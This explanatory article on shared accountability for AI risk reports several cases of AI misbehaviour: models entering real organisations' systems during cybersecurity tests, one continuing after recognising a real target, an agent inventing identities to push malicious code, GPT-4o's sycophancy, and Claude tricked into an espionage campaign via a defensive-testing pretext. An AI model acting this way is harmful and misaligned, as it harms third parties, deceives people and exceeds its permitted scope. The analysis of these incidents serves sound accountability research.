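# Shared accountability for AI risk among frontier labs, developers, users, assessors, market actors and governments

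## The claim and the six groups of actors

Shared accountability for AI risk is the view that several kinds of actor must answer for the dangers of artificial intelligence. An AI system rarely has a single maker. One company trains a general-purpose model, another builds a product on it, and a hospital, a bank or a private person uses the product, while auditors, investors and public authorities influence it from outside. When the system does harm, or looks likely to, these parties can disagree about who should have prevented it, who should act now and who should bear the cost. Some proposals put the burden mainly on the frontier labs, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models. Shared accountability gives these labs a special place but assigns duties to the other actors too.

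Percy and d'Avila Garcez (2026) set out this view in a short article, *The AI Accountability Ecosystem in the Era of Large Language Models*, dated 14 May 2026. Chris Percy works at the University of Warwick, and Artur d'Avila Garcez is a professor of computer science at City St George's, University of London. The article does not seem to have passed peer review. The City St George's repository lists it as a submitted preprint, the university still called it a preprint in a press notice after that summer's G7 summit, and no peer-reviewed version appears to have come out by October 2026.

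### Four claims and their hedges

The view itself fills three sentences in a passage about monitoring. It contains four claims:

- Frontier labs, application developers, users, assessors, market actors and governments are all "potential loci for risk origination or observation". Any of them, in other words, may create a risk or notice one.
- Frontier labs "might" have the quickest reactions and the most direct view and control "in most cases".
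- Labs "do bear important responsibility".
- The other groups "cannot slough off all their duties to them".

Several hedges limit the claim. "Potential" requires only that a group could create risks, so an investor need not create them as often as a lab does for the claim to hold. Because of the "or", a group that only notices risks counts too. "Might" and "in most cases" allow for situations in which somebody else is quicker, such as a hospital that can simply switch off a faulty tool. The word "all" weakens the last claim considerably, since a company that handed nine of its ten duties to a lab would still comply with it. Hardly anyone would dispute the last claim in that literal form, so the version worth testing is that each group keeps some substantial duties.

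Who can create or notice a risk and who reacts fastest are factual questions, but what the labs and the other groups owe is a moral or legal question that facts about speed do not settle. Percy and d'Avila Garcez mention the labs' speed and their responsibility in the same sentence, so a reader naturally infers the second from the first. That inference needs a premise they do not state, which is that whoever can most easily prevent a harm has a stronger duty to prevent it.

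Many people would accept the premise, but it does not always place the main responsibility on the labs. In *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI*, Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026) come close to stating it when they propose to allocate responsibility by each actor's contribution, knowledge, control and capacity to prevent harm. In the regulated British and European Union industries they write about, they would keep the firm that uses the AI, such as a bank, as "the primary responsible actor".

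### Who the six groups are

Percy and d'Avila Garcez arrange the groups in a figure, which they describe as a simplified schematic for a mixed market economy in a democracy. The core supply chain is in the middle and consists of frontier labs, such as OpenAI and Anthropic, application developers and users. An application developer builds a product or service on a model, usually someone else's. Brown (2023), in *Allocating accountability in AI supply chains*, gives the example of a company whose tool examines lung X-rays for signs of cancer. The company bought a voice-recognition model from another firm so that doctors could dictate their comments. The user in his example is a British National Health Service hospital. Users include both organisations that run an AI system in their own work, like this hospital, which are called deployers, and people who ask a chatbot for advice at home.

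Three layers surround this core. The nearest consists of assessors, who test, audit or certify AI systems or the firms that make them. They include designers of benchmarks (standard tests), red-teamers (people who attack a system on purpose to find its weaknesses), risk consultants, and external and internal auditors. One example is AVERI, an organisation devoted to auditing frontier AI, which Miles Brundage, formerly of OpenAI, launched in January 2026. According to MINT Lab's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026), AVERI's founding framework defined four levels of assurance and made deep, secure access to labs' unpublished information a condition of credible audits.

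Market actors, the next group, are the investors, creditors, insurers, employees and trade bodies that influence AI firms through money, labour or contracts. One example is a venture capital firm with a stake in a lab. Governments form the outermost layer. MINT Lab gives the example of a law, signed by the governor of Illinois in July 2026, that will require frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to commission independent audits of their compliance and publish summaries.

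According to the caption, all three layers can hold the core to account, but reaction speed and directness of control fall from one layer to the next. The Illinois law fits this pattern because its audit duty begins only on 1 January 2028, almost eighteen months after the law was signed, though governments also have tools other than legislation. The paper does not measure either quantity. The caption also does not rank labs, application developers and users against one another. The claim that labs react faster than the other two rests entirely on the sentence containing "might".

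The groups are better understood as roles than as kinds of organisation. In *Mapping the AI Supply Chain*, Cen, Gailmard and colleagues (2026) extracted relationships between firms from more than 13,000 public documents and mapped a network of about 9,700 actors, many of which have several roles. OpenAI, for example, is a research lab, a model provider and the deployer of its own chatbot. Individuals can also fit more than one group. A lab's internal auditor is an assessor employed by the lab, and an engineer there counts as a market actor although her work is part of what the lab does. A firm with two roles presumably takes on the duties of both, and it cannot use one role to avoid the duties of the other.

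*Mapping AI Policy* (2026), from the Institute for Law & AI, instead divides the field into seven stages: chip designers and manufacturers, cloud providers, data suppliers, model developers, application deployers, enabling platforms, and end users. The six groups have no separate category for chips, cloud computing or data. This gap matters because, as Cen and colleagues point out, firms that control scarce resources at the top of the chain can set prices and indirectly control risks further down. But the seven stages leave out auditors, investors and governments, the actors a theory of accountability most needs.

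### From the application team to the supply chain

The 2026 article revises a scheme from *Accountability in AI* (Percy, Dragicevic and colleagues, 2021), which was written before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Three of the paper's four authors, including Percy, worked for Playtech, a gambling software company. The scheme put the team building an AI application at the centre, surrounded by four layers. From the inside out, these were the company's own board and senior managers; market counterparts such as investors and customers; civil society (activists, charities, the media and research groups); and government.

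Percy and colleagues treated the layers as one "ecosystem" because a mechanism can backfire when the mechanisms that should support it are missing. For example, Facebook cooperated with a civil rights audit from 2018 to 2020, and civil society responded mostly with criticism. Percy and colleagues suggest that the company had opened its processes to outsiders before examining them itself. They also studied a working system, a model that flags gamblers at risk of harm. They found that one operator's version was more accurate for women than for men. It caught different shares of at-risk men and women, and a correction narrowed that gap by 44% but somewhat reduced overall accuracy.

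According to Percy and d'Avila Garcez, applications in 2021 drew on cloud services and standard code libraries, and most of the risk lay in the application itself. By 2026, a growing share of applications depended on a large language model, a system trained on vast quantities of text to produce language. The lab that owns the model revises it without an advance schedule and only weakly understands its new capabilities. Percy and d'Avila Garcez therefore extended accountability from the application team to the whole supply chain.

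Under the new scheme, each participant is accountable for its own contribution. A lab provides documentation, test results and safety guarantees, which an application developer relies on by contract. Independent auditors check the claims at several points. The authors call this accountability "composable", and they use it to outline an answer to the objection that sharing accountability dilutes it.

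The unpredictability of language models leads to two further changes. First, the article puts more weight on monitoring systems after release, because developers cannot foresee many failures and misuses. For this it relies on the International AI Safety Report 2026, which found that systems often do well in controlled tests and then behave unpredictably in real conditions. Second, the article makes users accountable in their own right, because they shape a model's output through their prompts and some deliberately work around its safeguards. Percy and d'Avila Garcez insist that this does not shift blame away from developers.

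They also expect sufficiently autonomous AI agents to answer for their conduct, much as other users do. It is hard to see how this would work without knowing what consequences an AI agent could face.

### Accountability, causation, liability and duty

The press notice from City St George's ends with the statement that promoting accountability in AI "shouldn't be controversial at all". Bovens (2007), in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, attributes such agreement to the vagueness of the term, describing accountability as "one of those golden concepts that no one can be against" and one that can mean many different things to different people.

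Bovens studied the European Union's institutions and wanted a test of whether an official or agency is accountable. He defined accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum, which can be a court, a parliament, an audit office, a superior or a journalist. The actor has an obligation to explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. Bovens preferred "consequences" to "sanctions" because some forums, such as ombudsmen, often cannot punish anyone but still obtain redress. The forum need not impose the consequences itself. For example, an audit office may expose waste, and parliament then puts pressure on the minister. But consequences must be possible, because otherwise the actor is only providing information.

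By this test, a lab that publishes a long safety report is only being transparent. It becomes accountable when a specific body can question the report, judge the lab by it and impose consequences. In *LAAF*, a review of 122 studies on applications of language models, Chaturvedi, Ahmad and colleagues (2026) adopt the same actor-and-forum account and complain that the literature uses accountability interchangeably with transparency, explainability or liability.

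In 2021, Percy and colleagues defined accountability more loosely. They used Bovens's conditions for the strongest mechanisms but also counted "softer forms of leverage or influence". The 2026 article adds no definition of its own. The looser definition matters most for market actors, because a customer who threatens to change supplier has leverage over a lab, even though the lab may owe that customer no explanation.

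Accountability is different from causal responsibility. Duff (2009), in *Legal and Moral Responsibility*, imagines a driver who damages someone's parked car. She is causally responsible because her driving is part of why the car has a dent. She is also accountable, because the owner may fairly demand an explanation, weigh it and blame her if it is poor. Duff calls this answerability.

Whether the driver is liable depends on the explanation for the damage. If she swerved to avoid a small boy who had run into the road, or if the steering failed suddenly although she had looked after the car, she still caused the damage and had to answer for it, but she is not to blame. Duff is concerned with moral blame and criminal conviction, but legal liability more broadly also includes having to pay compensation.

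A duty is different again because it exists before anything has gone wrong. The driver ought to have her car checked regularly. If she did not, the owner can blame her for the failed steering, even though she could do nothing at the moment of the crash. If she neglects the checks but never causes any damage, she has still broken the duty. She may pay a garage to do the checks, but this delegates the task, and she may still have to answer for the result. She transfers the duty only if she no longer has to answer for the result at all.

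Percy and d'Avila Garcez switch between these ideas without saying so. "Origination" concerns causes, "duties" concerns what a group ought to do, and "important responsibility" could mean any of the four. The distinction matters in practice because a lab may cause a risk without being at fault, and an insurer may have a duty to pass on a warning about a risk it did nothing to create. Showing that all six groups can originate or observe risks therefore does not show that all six are accountable for them. To be accountable, each group also needs a forum, meaning someone to whom it must explain itself. The figure's caption in effect makes labs, application developers and users the actors, and assessors, market actors and governments their forums. It names no forum for an auditor, an investor or a ministry.

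### People outside the six groups, and the missing data

The patient in Brown's example does not operate the X-ray tool, so she belongs to none of the six groups, although she has the most to lose if it misses a tumour. Reed and colleagues call someone in her position the recipient, a person who experiences an AI system's action without having any part in producing it.

Civil society is also missing. It had its own layer in 2021, and the 2026 article still mentions it as a source of reports about failures, but does not count it among the six groups. Since the article also says that the rest of the original framework remains valid, the omission looks more like an oversight than a change of mind.

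Recipients and civil society belong on the list because it covers those who notice risks and hold others to account, as well as those who owe duties. Leaving them out would be defensible if the list covered only those who owe duties, since patients and charities have no comparable duties to shed. The *AI Accountability Policy Report* (2024) from NTIA, the US government's telecommunications and information agency, includes civil society, workers, researchers and affected communities among those who should have the power to expose problems and hold the responsible parties to account.

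Percy and d'Avila Garcez work through one hypothetical case, a surveillance system that its users apply beyond its purpose. They present no data of their own, whereas the 2021 paper had a gambling model to test. This lack of data is common in the field. Chaturvedi and colleagues found that researchers had argued for most accountability mechanisms but measured few of them. Percy and d'Avila Garcez concede that their scheme would be hard to design, implement and oversee, and that without credible tests and shared information, private mechanisms such as audits and contracts could become "fragmented, performative, or captured by dominant actors".

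## What it means to originate a risk

Percy and d'Avila Garcez do not define "origination", so their claim that all six groups can originate risks is hard to check. A workable definition is that an actor originates a risk when, by acting or failing to act, it creates the risk or makes it larger. "Risk" here means the possibility of a harm, and its size depends on how likely and how serious the harm is. An actor can therefore originate a risk even if the harm never happens.

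### A test with two comparisons

The natural test is whether the risk would have been absent or smaller if this actor had behaved differently and everyone else had behaved the same. Courts often apply a similar "but for" test to harms. Let R(a, o) be the size of the risk when the actor does a and the others do o. If the actor could have done a′ instead, its contribution is R(a, o) − R(a′, o), and the actor passes the test if this is above zero.

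On its own, this comparison counts too many actors as originators. Suppose a company puts a dangerous chatbot online and the government does not ban it. A ban would have reduced the risk, so the government counts as an originator along with the company, although it only failed to stop a risk that the company had made. We can separate the two by also comparing the actual risk with the risk if the actor had played no part in making, funding, testing, regulating or using the system. Without the company there would be no chatbot, but without the government the chatbot would be just as dangerous, so only the company originated the risk. This is true even if the company contributed by omitting something, such as a safety check, because the check was part of its own activity.

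The second comparison also excludes people who are merely exposed to the risk. If an AI agent enters a firm's systems during someone else's experiment, the firm might have reduced the danger by protecting itself better, but it had no part in the experiment, so there is no contribution to take away. Where harm occurs is therefore a poor guide to where the risk began. Blame is a separate matter, since an actor can pass both comparisons without having had any way to foresee the danger.

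### Where the test strains

Some contributions are harmless alone but dangerous in combination. Percy and d'Avila Garcez imagine a surveillance system that passes from a model provider through a platform and an integrator to the agency that uses it. Analysts at the agency discover that certain prompts make the model infer people's political affiliations. The model's ability to draw inferences might do no damage in another product, and the agency's interest in public messages might do little damage without a machine to profile the people who wrote them.

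In an invented example with two contributors, the risk is zero with either contribution alone and 10 with both. Withdrawing either one reduces the risk by 10, so each actor is credited with 10, and the total is 20, twice the actual risk. The withdrawal test correctly identifies both actors but cannot divide the risk between them. The Shapley value, a method from game theory, divides it by averaging what each contributor adds over every order in which the contributors could join. Here it assigns 5 to each. But it requires an estimate of the risk for every combination of contributors, and it is hard to see where such estimates would come from in a real AI supply chain.

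The opposite problem arises when one contribution can replace another. If two labs release equally capable models and a criminal needs only one, withdrawing either model leaves the risk unchanged. Neither lab then passes a test that asks whether removing its contribution would change the risk, yet it would be absurd to conclude that nobody originated it. Legal theorists handle such cases by asking whether an act was a necessary part of a set of conditions sufficient for the harm. Each lab's release meets this test because the criminal could have caused the harm with that model alone, but not without any model.

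### Labs and application developers

A lab can originate a risk by changing how it trains a model. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company said the update had made the model noticeably more sycophantic. The model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive acts. OpenAI acknowledged that this behaviour could raise safety concerns, including about mental health and emotional over-reliance. The company began to withdraw the update on 28 April.

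GPT-4o became sycophantic because of how it was trained. OpenAI uses people's thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a training signal, and in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025) it said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully accounted for how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users, according to the same announcement, so one training choice can affect a very large number of people.

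Users contributed to the result by supplying the ratings, but OpenAI decided how much the ratings should count. Withdrawing the update also came close to running the test in practice, because the users stayed the same while OpenAI went back to an earlier model, and the added sycophancy disappeared. This is good evidence that OpenAI had increased a risk. Showing that the update harmed particular people would need separate proof.

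For application developers, the clearest case is the 2021 gambling model. When Percy and his colleagues narrowed the gap in how well it identified at-risk men and women, the gamblers and their records stayed the same, so the developer's choices must have caused a good part of the gap. Origination always concerns a particular risk rather than the balance of all risks. In this case, the correction made the model less accurate overall, so reducing one risk probably increased another.

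That model did not depend on a frontier lab. A developer that builds on a lab's model typically contributes the integration, meaning the data, tools and channels it connects the model to. Willison (2026) quotes the cryptographer Matthew Green on what could go wrong. In OpenAI's training runs, AI agents communicated through a shared store of software packages, although the company had meant to keep them apart. Green imagines personal agents that many people use independently, communicating in the same way through email, Slack or WhatsApp. He argues that this setup has exactly the ingredients of a worm, a program that spreads by itself from one machine to the next.

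If Green is right, the developer who connects the agents to the channels creates a danger that neither posed separately. His argument shows how an integration could originate a risk, but he describes only the conditions for a worm, not one that has actually spread.

### Users: the GTG-1002 campaign

In mid-September 2025 Anthropic detected suspicious activity on its systems, which it attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group it labelled GTG-1002. It described the activity that November in *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025). According to a summary by the law firm Paul, Weiss, *Anthropic disrupts first documented case of large scale AI orchestrated cyberattack*, the group tried to infiltrate about 30 targets around the world, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. The group tricked Anthropic's model,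 Claude, into treating the work as defensive security testing, and Claude carried out 80 to 90% of the operation independently. These figures and the attribution come from Anthropic, and outsiders cannot easily check them.

The group originated the risk even though the model did most of the work. The group was the only actor in the supply chain that decided to spy on those 30 organisations, and the campaign would not have happened without that decision. An actor's share of the work is therefore a bad measure of how much of the risk it originates.

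Anthropic also contributed by supplying the model and the safeguards that the group bypassed. In its full report, the company called its safeguards generally effective but said that malicious actors continually look for ways around them. The size of its contribution depends on what the group would have done without Claude. The National CIO Review's *Claude at the Center of the First Documented AI-Driven Cyberattack* recounts Anthropic's warning that people could exploit other models with similar capabilities in the same way. If the test holds everyone else's behaviour fixed, the group does not look for another model, and Anthropic's contribution is large. If the group can switch, the contribution shrinks to whatever advantage Claude had over the next best model. Holding others' behaviour fixed helps identify who took part, but it exaggerates what a single actor could have prevented.

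There have been other cases like GTG-1002. Malpedia, a catalogue of malware and malware reports, lists 37 more labels of this kind under a misuse report that Anthropic published in September 2026.

### Assessors: the breaches during Irregular's tests

Irregular, a company in Tel Aviv, runs simulated cyberattacks for frontier labs to show them what a model can do before they release it. In one common exercise, the model has to find information hidden in a fictional company's network. After the Hugging Face breach of July 2026, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 of its own cybersecurity test runs. It reported in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) that in six runs involving Irregular's test environments, Claude models had entered the systems of three real organisations.

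The prompt had told the models that they were in a simulation with no internet access. They did have access, and they mostly treated the real systems they reached as part of the exercise. In one scenario, the fictional target had the same name as a real website domain. Within a week, OpenAI and Meta disclosed similar incidents (Hamit, 2026, *Meta AI model hacks outside company during security test*). In September, Google confirmed that its Gemini model had entered three companies' systems during Irregular's tests in May (Hindustan Times, *Gemini hacked 3 AI companies during testing by cybersecurity firm*).

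Meta blamed "a misconfiguration by Irregular", in a statement that Griffin and Metz quote in *Meta AI model accessed internet, hacked outside firm during testing*. OpenAI also pointed to a misconfigured environment at Irregular, according to ITPro's *AI testing firm Irregular the source of ‘misconfigurations’*.

Anthropic instead referred to a misunderstanding between itself and its partner. It listed precautions on both sides that could have helped, such as checking every route to the internet before the tests and watching the logs during them, and said it would approach the repairs "as if the responsibility were ours alone". That promise applied only to the repairs, since Anthropic also said that many factors had contributed to the problem.

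Heather Adkins, Google's vice-president of security engineering, said that Google had worked with its partner on changes to the partner's testing. She also stressed that Gemini had stopped in all three cases, as Financial Express reports in *How Google Gemini hacked 3 companies during AI safety tests*. Google did not announce the incidents at the time because it believed its safety measures had worked. ETV Bharat's *Google Confirms Gemini AI Hacked Three Companies During Cybersecurity Test* (2026) adds that the company saw no sign of the model acting against its training.

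In its own account, *Addressing Recent Incidents*, Irregular acknowledged that internet access had been available unintentionally. It attributed the clash of names to "human oversight", and also wrote that the real domain was not widely known and that people keep registering new domains that may coincide with a fictional name. Alan Woodward, a computer scientist at the University of Surrey, objected in The Record's *Irregular faces criticism over ‘spin’ in AI hacking postmortem* that these three explanations for the clash imply, in order, a failed process, an unavoidable limitation and an accident of timing, and that only one of them can be the actual cause.

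Woodward's objection affects how the test applies to the clash of names. If a better check would have found the domain, Irregular could have behaved otherwise and contributed to the risk by not doing so. If no reasonable check would have found it, Irregular could hardly have avoided the clash. In either case, Irregular clearly passes the test because it left the connection to the internet open. Had it closed the connection, the models could not have reached any real company, whatever the fictional one was called.

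The labs also pass this test, though less certainly. Telling the models they had no internet access would have been accurate and harmless in a closed environment. Because the environment was open, the statement gave them a reason to mistake real targets for fictional ones. Anthropic thought Claude probably would not have gone onto the internet at all if the prompt had clearly stated which systems were in scope. Irregular pointed out that its scenario's instructions contained the intended target's internal addresses, but supplying those addresses does not forbid a model from looking elsewhere.

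The labs' training also mattered. Of the three Claude models involved, the oldest, Opus 4.7, continued after recognising that it had reached a real system, while an internal research model stopped, as did Gemini. Irregular's mistake was much the same for all of them, so the models account for at least part of the difference in what followed. Anthropic cautions that its three incidents were not a controlled comparison. Even so, Meta's short statement can be accurate about the configuration and still leave out what the labs contributed.

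Such incidents were rare. Anthropic's six runs were about one in 23,500 of those it reviewed, although it later disclosed a fourth incident. Irregular put the rate at fewer than one in 10,000 advanced simulations but did not say how many incidents there were in total.

### Market actors and the pressure of competition

Irregular also said that it usually has 48 to 72 hours for a round of testing, which generally involves thousands of simulations or more. Someone has evidently decided that the results cannot wait long, probably because of pressure from investors and competitors.

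*Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) makes the case against them. It cites an estimate by The Information, a technology news outlet, that Anthropic entered agreements for computing power worth up to $517 billion in the eleven months to August 2026. Many of these commitments run years ahead, and the company is also preparing to sell shares to the public. A lab with such obligations needs revenue soon, so delay becomes expensive. Rosenbacke and colleagues conclude that the capital behind the labs "bets on speed" and prevents them from slowing down. They also argue that because each lab can slow itself but not its rivals, all of them move faster than any thinks wise.

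People inside the industry say much the same. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for a slower pace in September 2026, and Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at both companies, resigned from Anthropic and said that the labs were racing towards self-improving systems. These people know the pressure first-hand, but an executive who says that no lab can slow down alone is also explaining why his own lab has not done so.

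None of this measures how much the pressure has reduced safety work. A good study would compare how long labs spend on testing when a rival is about to launch and when none is. Rosenbacke and colleagues offer an argument about incentives, and Irregular does not say who set its deadlines or whether more time would have led it to notice the open connection. The claim that competition shortens safety work is plausible, and the testimony supports it, but the evidence is much weaker than in the other cases.

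A lab that skips a test to beat a competitor originates the resulting risk itself, because rivalry between labs is their own conduct. An investor contributes only if its money or demands make the lab more likely to skip the test. Even then, a single investor's contribution may be close to zero, because another could take its place. Investors as a group may therefore increase a risk that hardly any of them could have reduced alone.

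### Governments: the AI Security Institute's tests

In the next case, a government body created a risk while trying to make AI safer. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests what frontier models can do, including whether they could help attackers. On 28 July 2026, its security team noticed unusual data leaving one of its research systems. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, the institute had run a cybersecurity exercise 122 times with seven models. In 10 of these runs, AI agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet, aimed at real people and organisations. In the most serious sequence, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented several identities to win approval for it, but a human maintainer refused. AISI has found no resulting real-world harm.

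Unlike Irregular, AISI opened the internet connection on purpose, so that the agents could download tools and the exercise would resemble a real attack. It also switched off the developers' filters against misuse. It did not tell the agents to keep away from real people, and in some runs a faulty prompt made the exercise appear impossible to solve within its limits. AISI accepts that its design choices enabled the behaviour "to some degree". It had judged an open connection acceptable for earlier, weaker models and did not revisit that judgement quickly enough. AISI clearly passes both comparisons, because a narrower connection would have reduced the risk and the tests would not have happened without AISI.

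The results also suggest that the risk came partly from the labs, because it varied with the model while AISI's conduct stayed roughly constant. Seventeen of the 19 actions came from Anthropic's Mythos 5, two from OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and none from the other five models. Nine of the 43 Mythos 5 runs (about 21%) went out of bounds, compared with one of the 35 GPT-5.6 Sol runs (about 3%). But the runs were not independent, because one agent left public instructions and accounts that later agents found and used. Most of the actions came from one agent's sustained effort, so the percentages are weak evidence of how often Mythos 5 would behave like this elsewhere.

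AISI belongs to the government, but it was doing the work of an assessor. Its tests show that a public body can originate a risk. To show that governing does so, the example would have to be a law or a regulation.

### Two hard examples

A regulator might require companies to add a feature that later causes harm. Percy and d'Avila Garcez describe a service in which several language models give therapy advice while one human therapist stands by to take over when a model produces something on a list of warning signs. They object that the therapist gets the responsibility without any real power, like the "driver" of a self-driving car whose attention fades as she learns to trust it. Suppose a regulator makes this arrangement compulsory, and services drop their automatic checks because they rely on the therapist. A patient then comes to harm that the old checks would have prevented.

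The regulator originated part of this risk, because the services would have kept their checks without the rule. This is true even though the regulator meant well and the rule prevented more harm elsewhere. The services contributed too, because the rule did not require them to drop any checks. If it had, their only alternatives would have been to break the law or close down. The test would still count them as contributors, but few people would blame them much. A regulator that had only allowed the arrangement would fail the second comparison, because the risk would have been no smaller without that regulator.

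The other hard example is a capability that nobody has discovered at release. A lab releases a model that, without the lab's knowledge, is very good at planning a certain kind of fraud, and for a year no one asks it to. The risk begins at release rather than with the first fraudster, because a risk is a possibility and someone could have asked from the first day. The lab therefore originated the risk, even if no test could have revealed the capability and the lab deserves no blame.

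The user becomes an originator herself if she uses her discovery to commit the fraud or publishes instructions, because either act makes the risk larger. If she only tells the lab privately, she has observed a risk without adding to it.

A risk can also originate from an unreleased model. One of the models that entered real systems during Irregular's tests was an internal research model. A hidden capability can become dangerous as soon as somebody gives the model tools and a network connection.

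### Why the contributions are unequal

Every group can originate risk. This claim is only about what is possible, so it needs just one credible route for each group, and the evidence for labs, users and assessors goes well beyond that. The evidence is weaker for developers, governments and market actors. The application developer in the documented case did not build on a lab's model, the government body was acting as a tester, and the case against investors depends on incentives and testimony.

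One example per group cannot show that the groups originate risk equally. The few available figures suggest large differences in reach. OpenAI changed a model in a product with 500 million weekly users, GTG-1002 targeted about 30 organisations, and AISI's agents went out of bounds in 10 runs. These figures do not measure severity, and a single successful attack on a chemical plant could do more damage than widespread flattery by a chatbot.

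The groups also depend on one another unequally. The GTG-1002 campaign, the breaches during Irregular's tests and AISI's incident all depended on a lab's model, whereas OpenAI needed no assessor or ministry to make GPT-4o more sycophantic. This is not enough to show that labs originate most AI risk, because anyone far enough up a supply chain, including chipmakers, passes a "but for" test for nearly everything that happens below.

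It would be fairer to compare how much each actor could have reduced the risk with the options it had, and how burdensome those options would have been. Irregular could have closed an internet connection that it had not meant to leave open. In the same incidents, Anthropic could have used a clearer prompt and closer monitoring. A single investor might have almost no way to reduce the risk. Whether legal liability should follow the same proportions is a further question.

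## What it means to observe a risk

The actor that originates a risk is often not the one that notices it. Irregular left an internet connection open during its tests, but it was Anthropic that found the breaches of three organisations when it went through its own records. Percy and d'Avila Garcez count both kinds of actor, but they do not define observation either. In ordinary terms, an actor observes a risk when it receives a sign of the risk and recognises it as one. To do any good, the observation must also reach somebody who can act. The whole process has four steps:

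1. Access: a sign of the risk reaches a place where the actor can look, such as a log, a complaint or an insurance claim.
2. Noticing: a person or a monitoring program picks the sign out from everything else there.
3. Interpreting: the actor works out that the sign points to a risk, and roughly which risk.
4. Telling: the actor informs someone who can reduce the risk.

An actor can complete one step of observing a risk and fail at the next. Anthropic, for instance, already held the records of Claude's breaches but had not noticed the breaches before it went looking for them.

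Before OpenAI released a sycophantic update to GPT-4o, testers noticed a sign of the problem, but nobody worked out how serious it was. According to the company's account, some expert testers said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI had no test for sycophancy at that stage of its process, its other results looked good, and the few users who tried the update seemed to like it, so the company released it.

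An actor may also understand a risk without telling anyone who can act on it. An employee who discovers a way around a model's safeguards may find it useful and keep it to herself, or she may report it to a manager who has no power over the model. Even when a warning goes to the right person, that person must notice it, interpret it and perhaps pass it on again.

Six groups of observers are much more useful than one only if they have their own access to signs of trouble. Suppose each of the four steps succeeds 80% of the time if the previous one has succeeded. A single actor then raises a useful warning in 0.8⁴, or about 41%, of cases. With six actors who observe independently, the chance that at least one raises a useful warning is 1 − (1 − 0.41)⁶, or about 96%. But if the other five know only what the first tells them, the chance stays at 41%.

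### What each group can see

The six groups do have different views of an AI system. The table gives the typical position of each.

| Group | What it sees | What is hidden from it |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier labs | Training runs, internal use, test results, and logs from the services they run | Most of the setting in which people use the outputs, and what happens to a model that others run themselves |
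| Application developers | Their product's inputs and outputs, technical errors, customer complaints | How the lab trained and tested the model, and often what customers do with the results |
| Users, including deployers | Strange outputs and the effects on their work, customers or patients | The model's inner workings and test history, and whether other users have the same problem |
| Assessors | Whatever systems, documents and staff their access covers | Anything outside that access, and changes made after the assessment |
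| Market actors | Insurers see claims, investors see accounts and forecasts, employees see their own part of the work | Insurers miss harms that nobody claims for, investors miss technical details, employees miss what other teams keep from them |
| Governments | Reports that the law requires, complaints from the public, intelligence | Problems that nobody has to report, and most private logs |

Parties differ in when they observe a risk as much as in what they observe. A lab's engineer may see a problem during training, months before release. An insurer sees it only after someone has claimed for a loss, but it can compare claims from many clients who know nothing of one another. A hospital that receives a strange result may blame its own staff, whereas an insurer with 20 similar claims has reason to suspect the product. A government's intelligence services may learn that a foreign group plans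 to misuse AI before the group starts using it.

Cobbe, Veale and Singh (2023), in *Understanding accountability in algorithmic supply chains*, call the limit of what an actor can see of its supply chain its "accountability horizon". An actor generally knows the companies it deals with directly and may know whom they deal with in turn, but often nothing beyond that. Its knowledge of these companies is also incomplete. A model's developer may not know what its customers use the model for, and the customers typically cannot examine the model or find out how the developer trained and tested it.

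Brown's X-ray tool shows how this hampers interpretation. Suppose the voice-recognition model sometimes drops the word "no" when a doctor dictates "no sign of a tumour". The doctor may notice the error, but she cannot easily tell whether the fault lies in the microphone, the X-ray tool or the voice model inside it. The firm that made the voice model could probably find out, but it may not know that any hospital uses its product. More generally, Cobbe and colleagues describe how faults spread down the chain to companies that learn of them only through unexpected behaviour and then struggle to trace their source.

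The chain can also change from one use to the next. In an example from Cobbe and colleagues, one service detects a face in a video and passes the image to a second company's service, which identifies the person. This may trigger a third system that records the person's presence and raises an alert. If no face appears in the video, the second and third systems don't run, and someone mapping the chain at that time would miss two of its participants.

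Cobbe and colleagues conclude that in many cases no single actor knows enough about both the model and its use to assess the risks reliably. They therefore doubt whether laws that depend on risk assessments suit AI supply chains at all. They argue from how these chains are organised and do not measure how much real companies know about one another. Their argument could equally support the less drastic conclusion that the actors must combine what they know. They suggest ways to do this, such as checking customers' identities and purposes, monitoring for misuse and tracking the flow of data, but warn that the checks and the monitoring let a provider see only a step or two further along the chain.

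Being one step further from a model's use can greatly reduce what a lab observes. Anthropic detected the GTG-1002 espionage campaign because the group was using Claude on Anthropic's own systems. If the group had used an open-weight model, whose parameters are published so that anyone can run it, Anthropic would have had no logs of the activity. The targets or an intelligence service would then have had to notice the campaign.

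### The gap between tests and use

The observations of deployers and users matter partly because tests before release don't reliably show how a model will behave afterwards. The International AI Safety Report 2026, a review of the evidence chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, calls the difference between test results and later behaviour an "evaluation gap".

This is partly because a test covers only a small sample of situations. Millions of users will try things that no tester thought of, connect the model to unfamiliar tools and keep conversations going for weeks. The International AI Safety Report also points out that models have become better at distinguishing tests from real use. A model that behaves well because it has recognised a test gives its testers false reassurance. By contrast, in the breaches during Irregular's tests, Claude mostly treated real systems as part of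 an exercise.

The gap shows that labs and assessors cannot see everything in advance, which supports the case for monitoring after release. But users will not necessarily notice what the testers missed. They see the effects of a system, but can misread them as easily as a lab can misread its test results. In the GPT-4o case, the users who tried the update before its general release seemed to like it, and flattery is a fault that people may reward with a thumbs-up.

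Monitoring in use cannot replace testing either. A test may reveal, long before any user asks, that a model can help someone build a weapon. If a lab waited for users to reveal that ability, the first sign might be an attack. Tests are better suited to rare, severe dangers, but monitoring is the better way to catch failures that depend on a setting the lab cannot reproduce.

### Which layer would notice which problem

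Percy and d'Avila Garcez illustrate their view of monitoring with their hypothetical surveillance system. Some prompts reveal people's political affiliations, the agency gradually expands the system from finding specific threats to monitoring the general population, and some users work around the safeguards.

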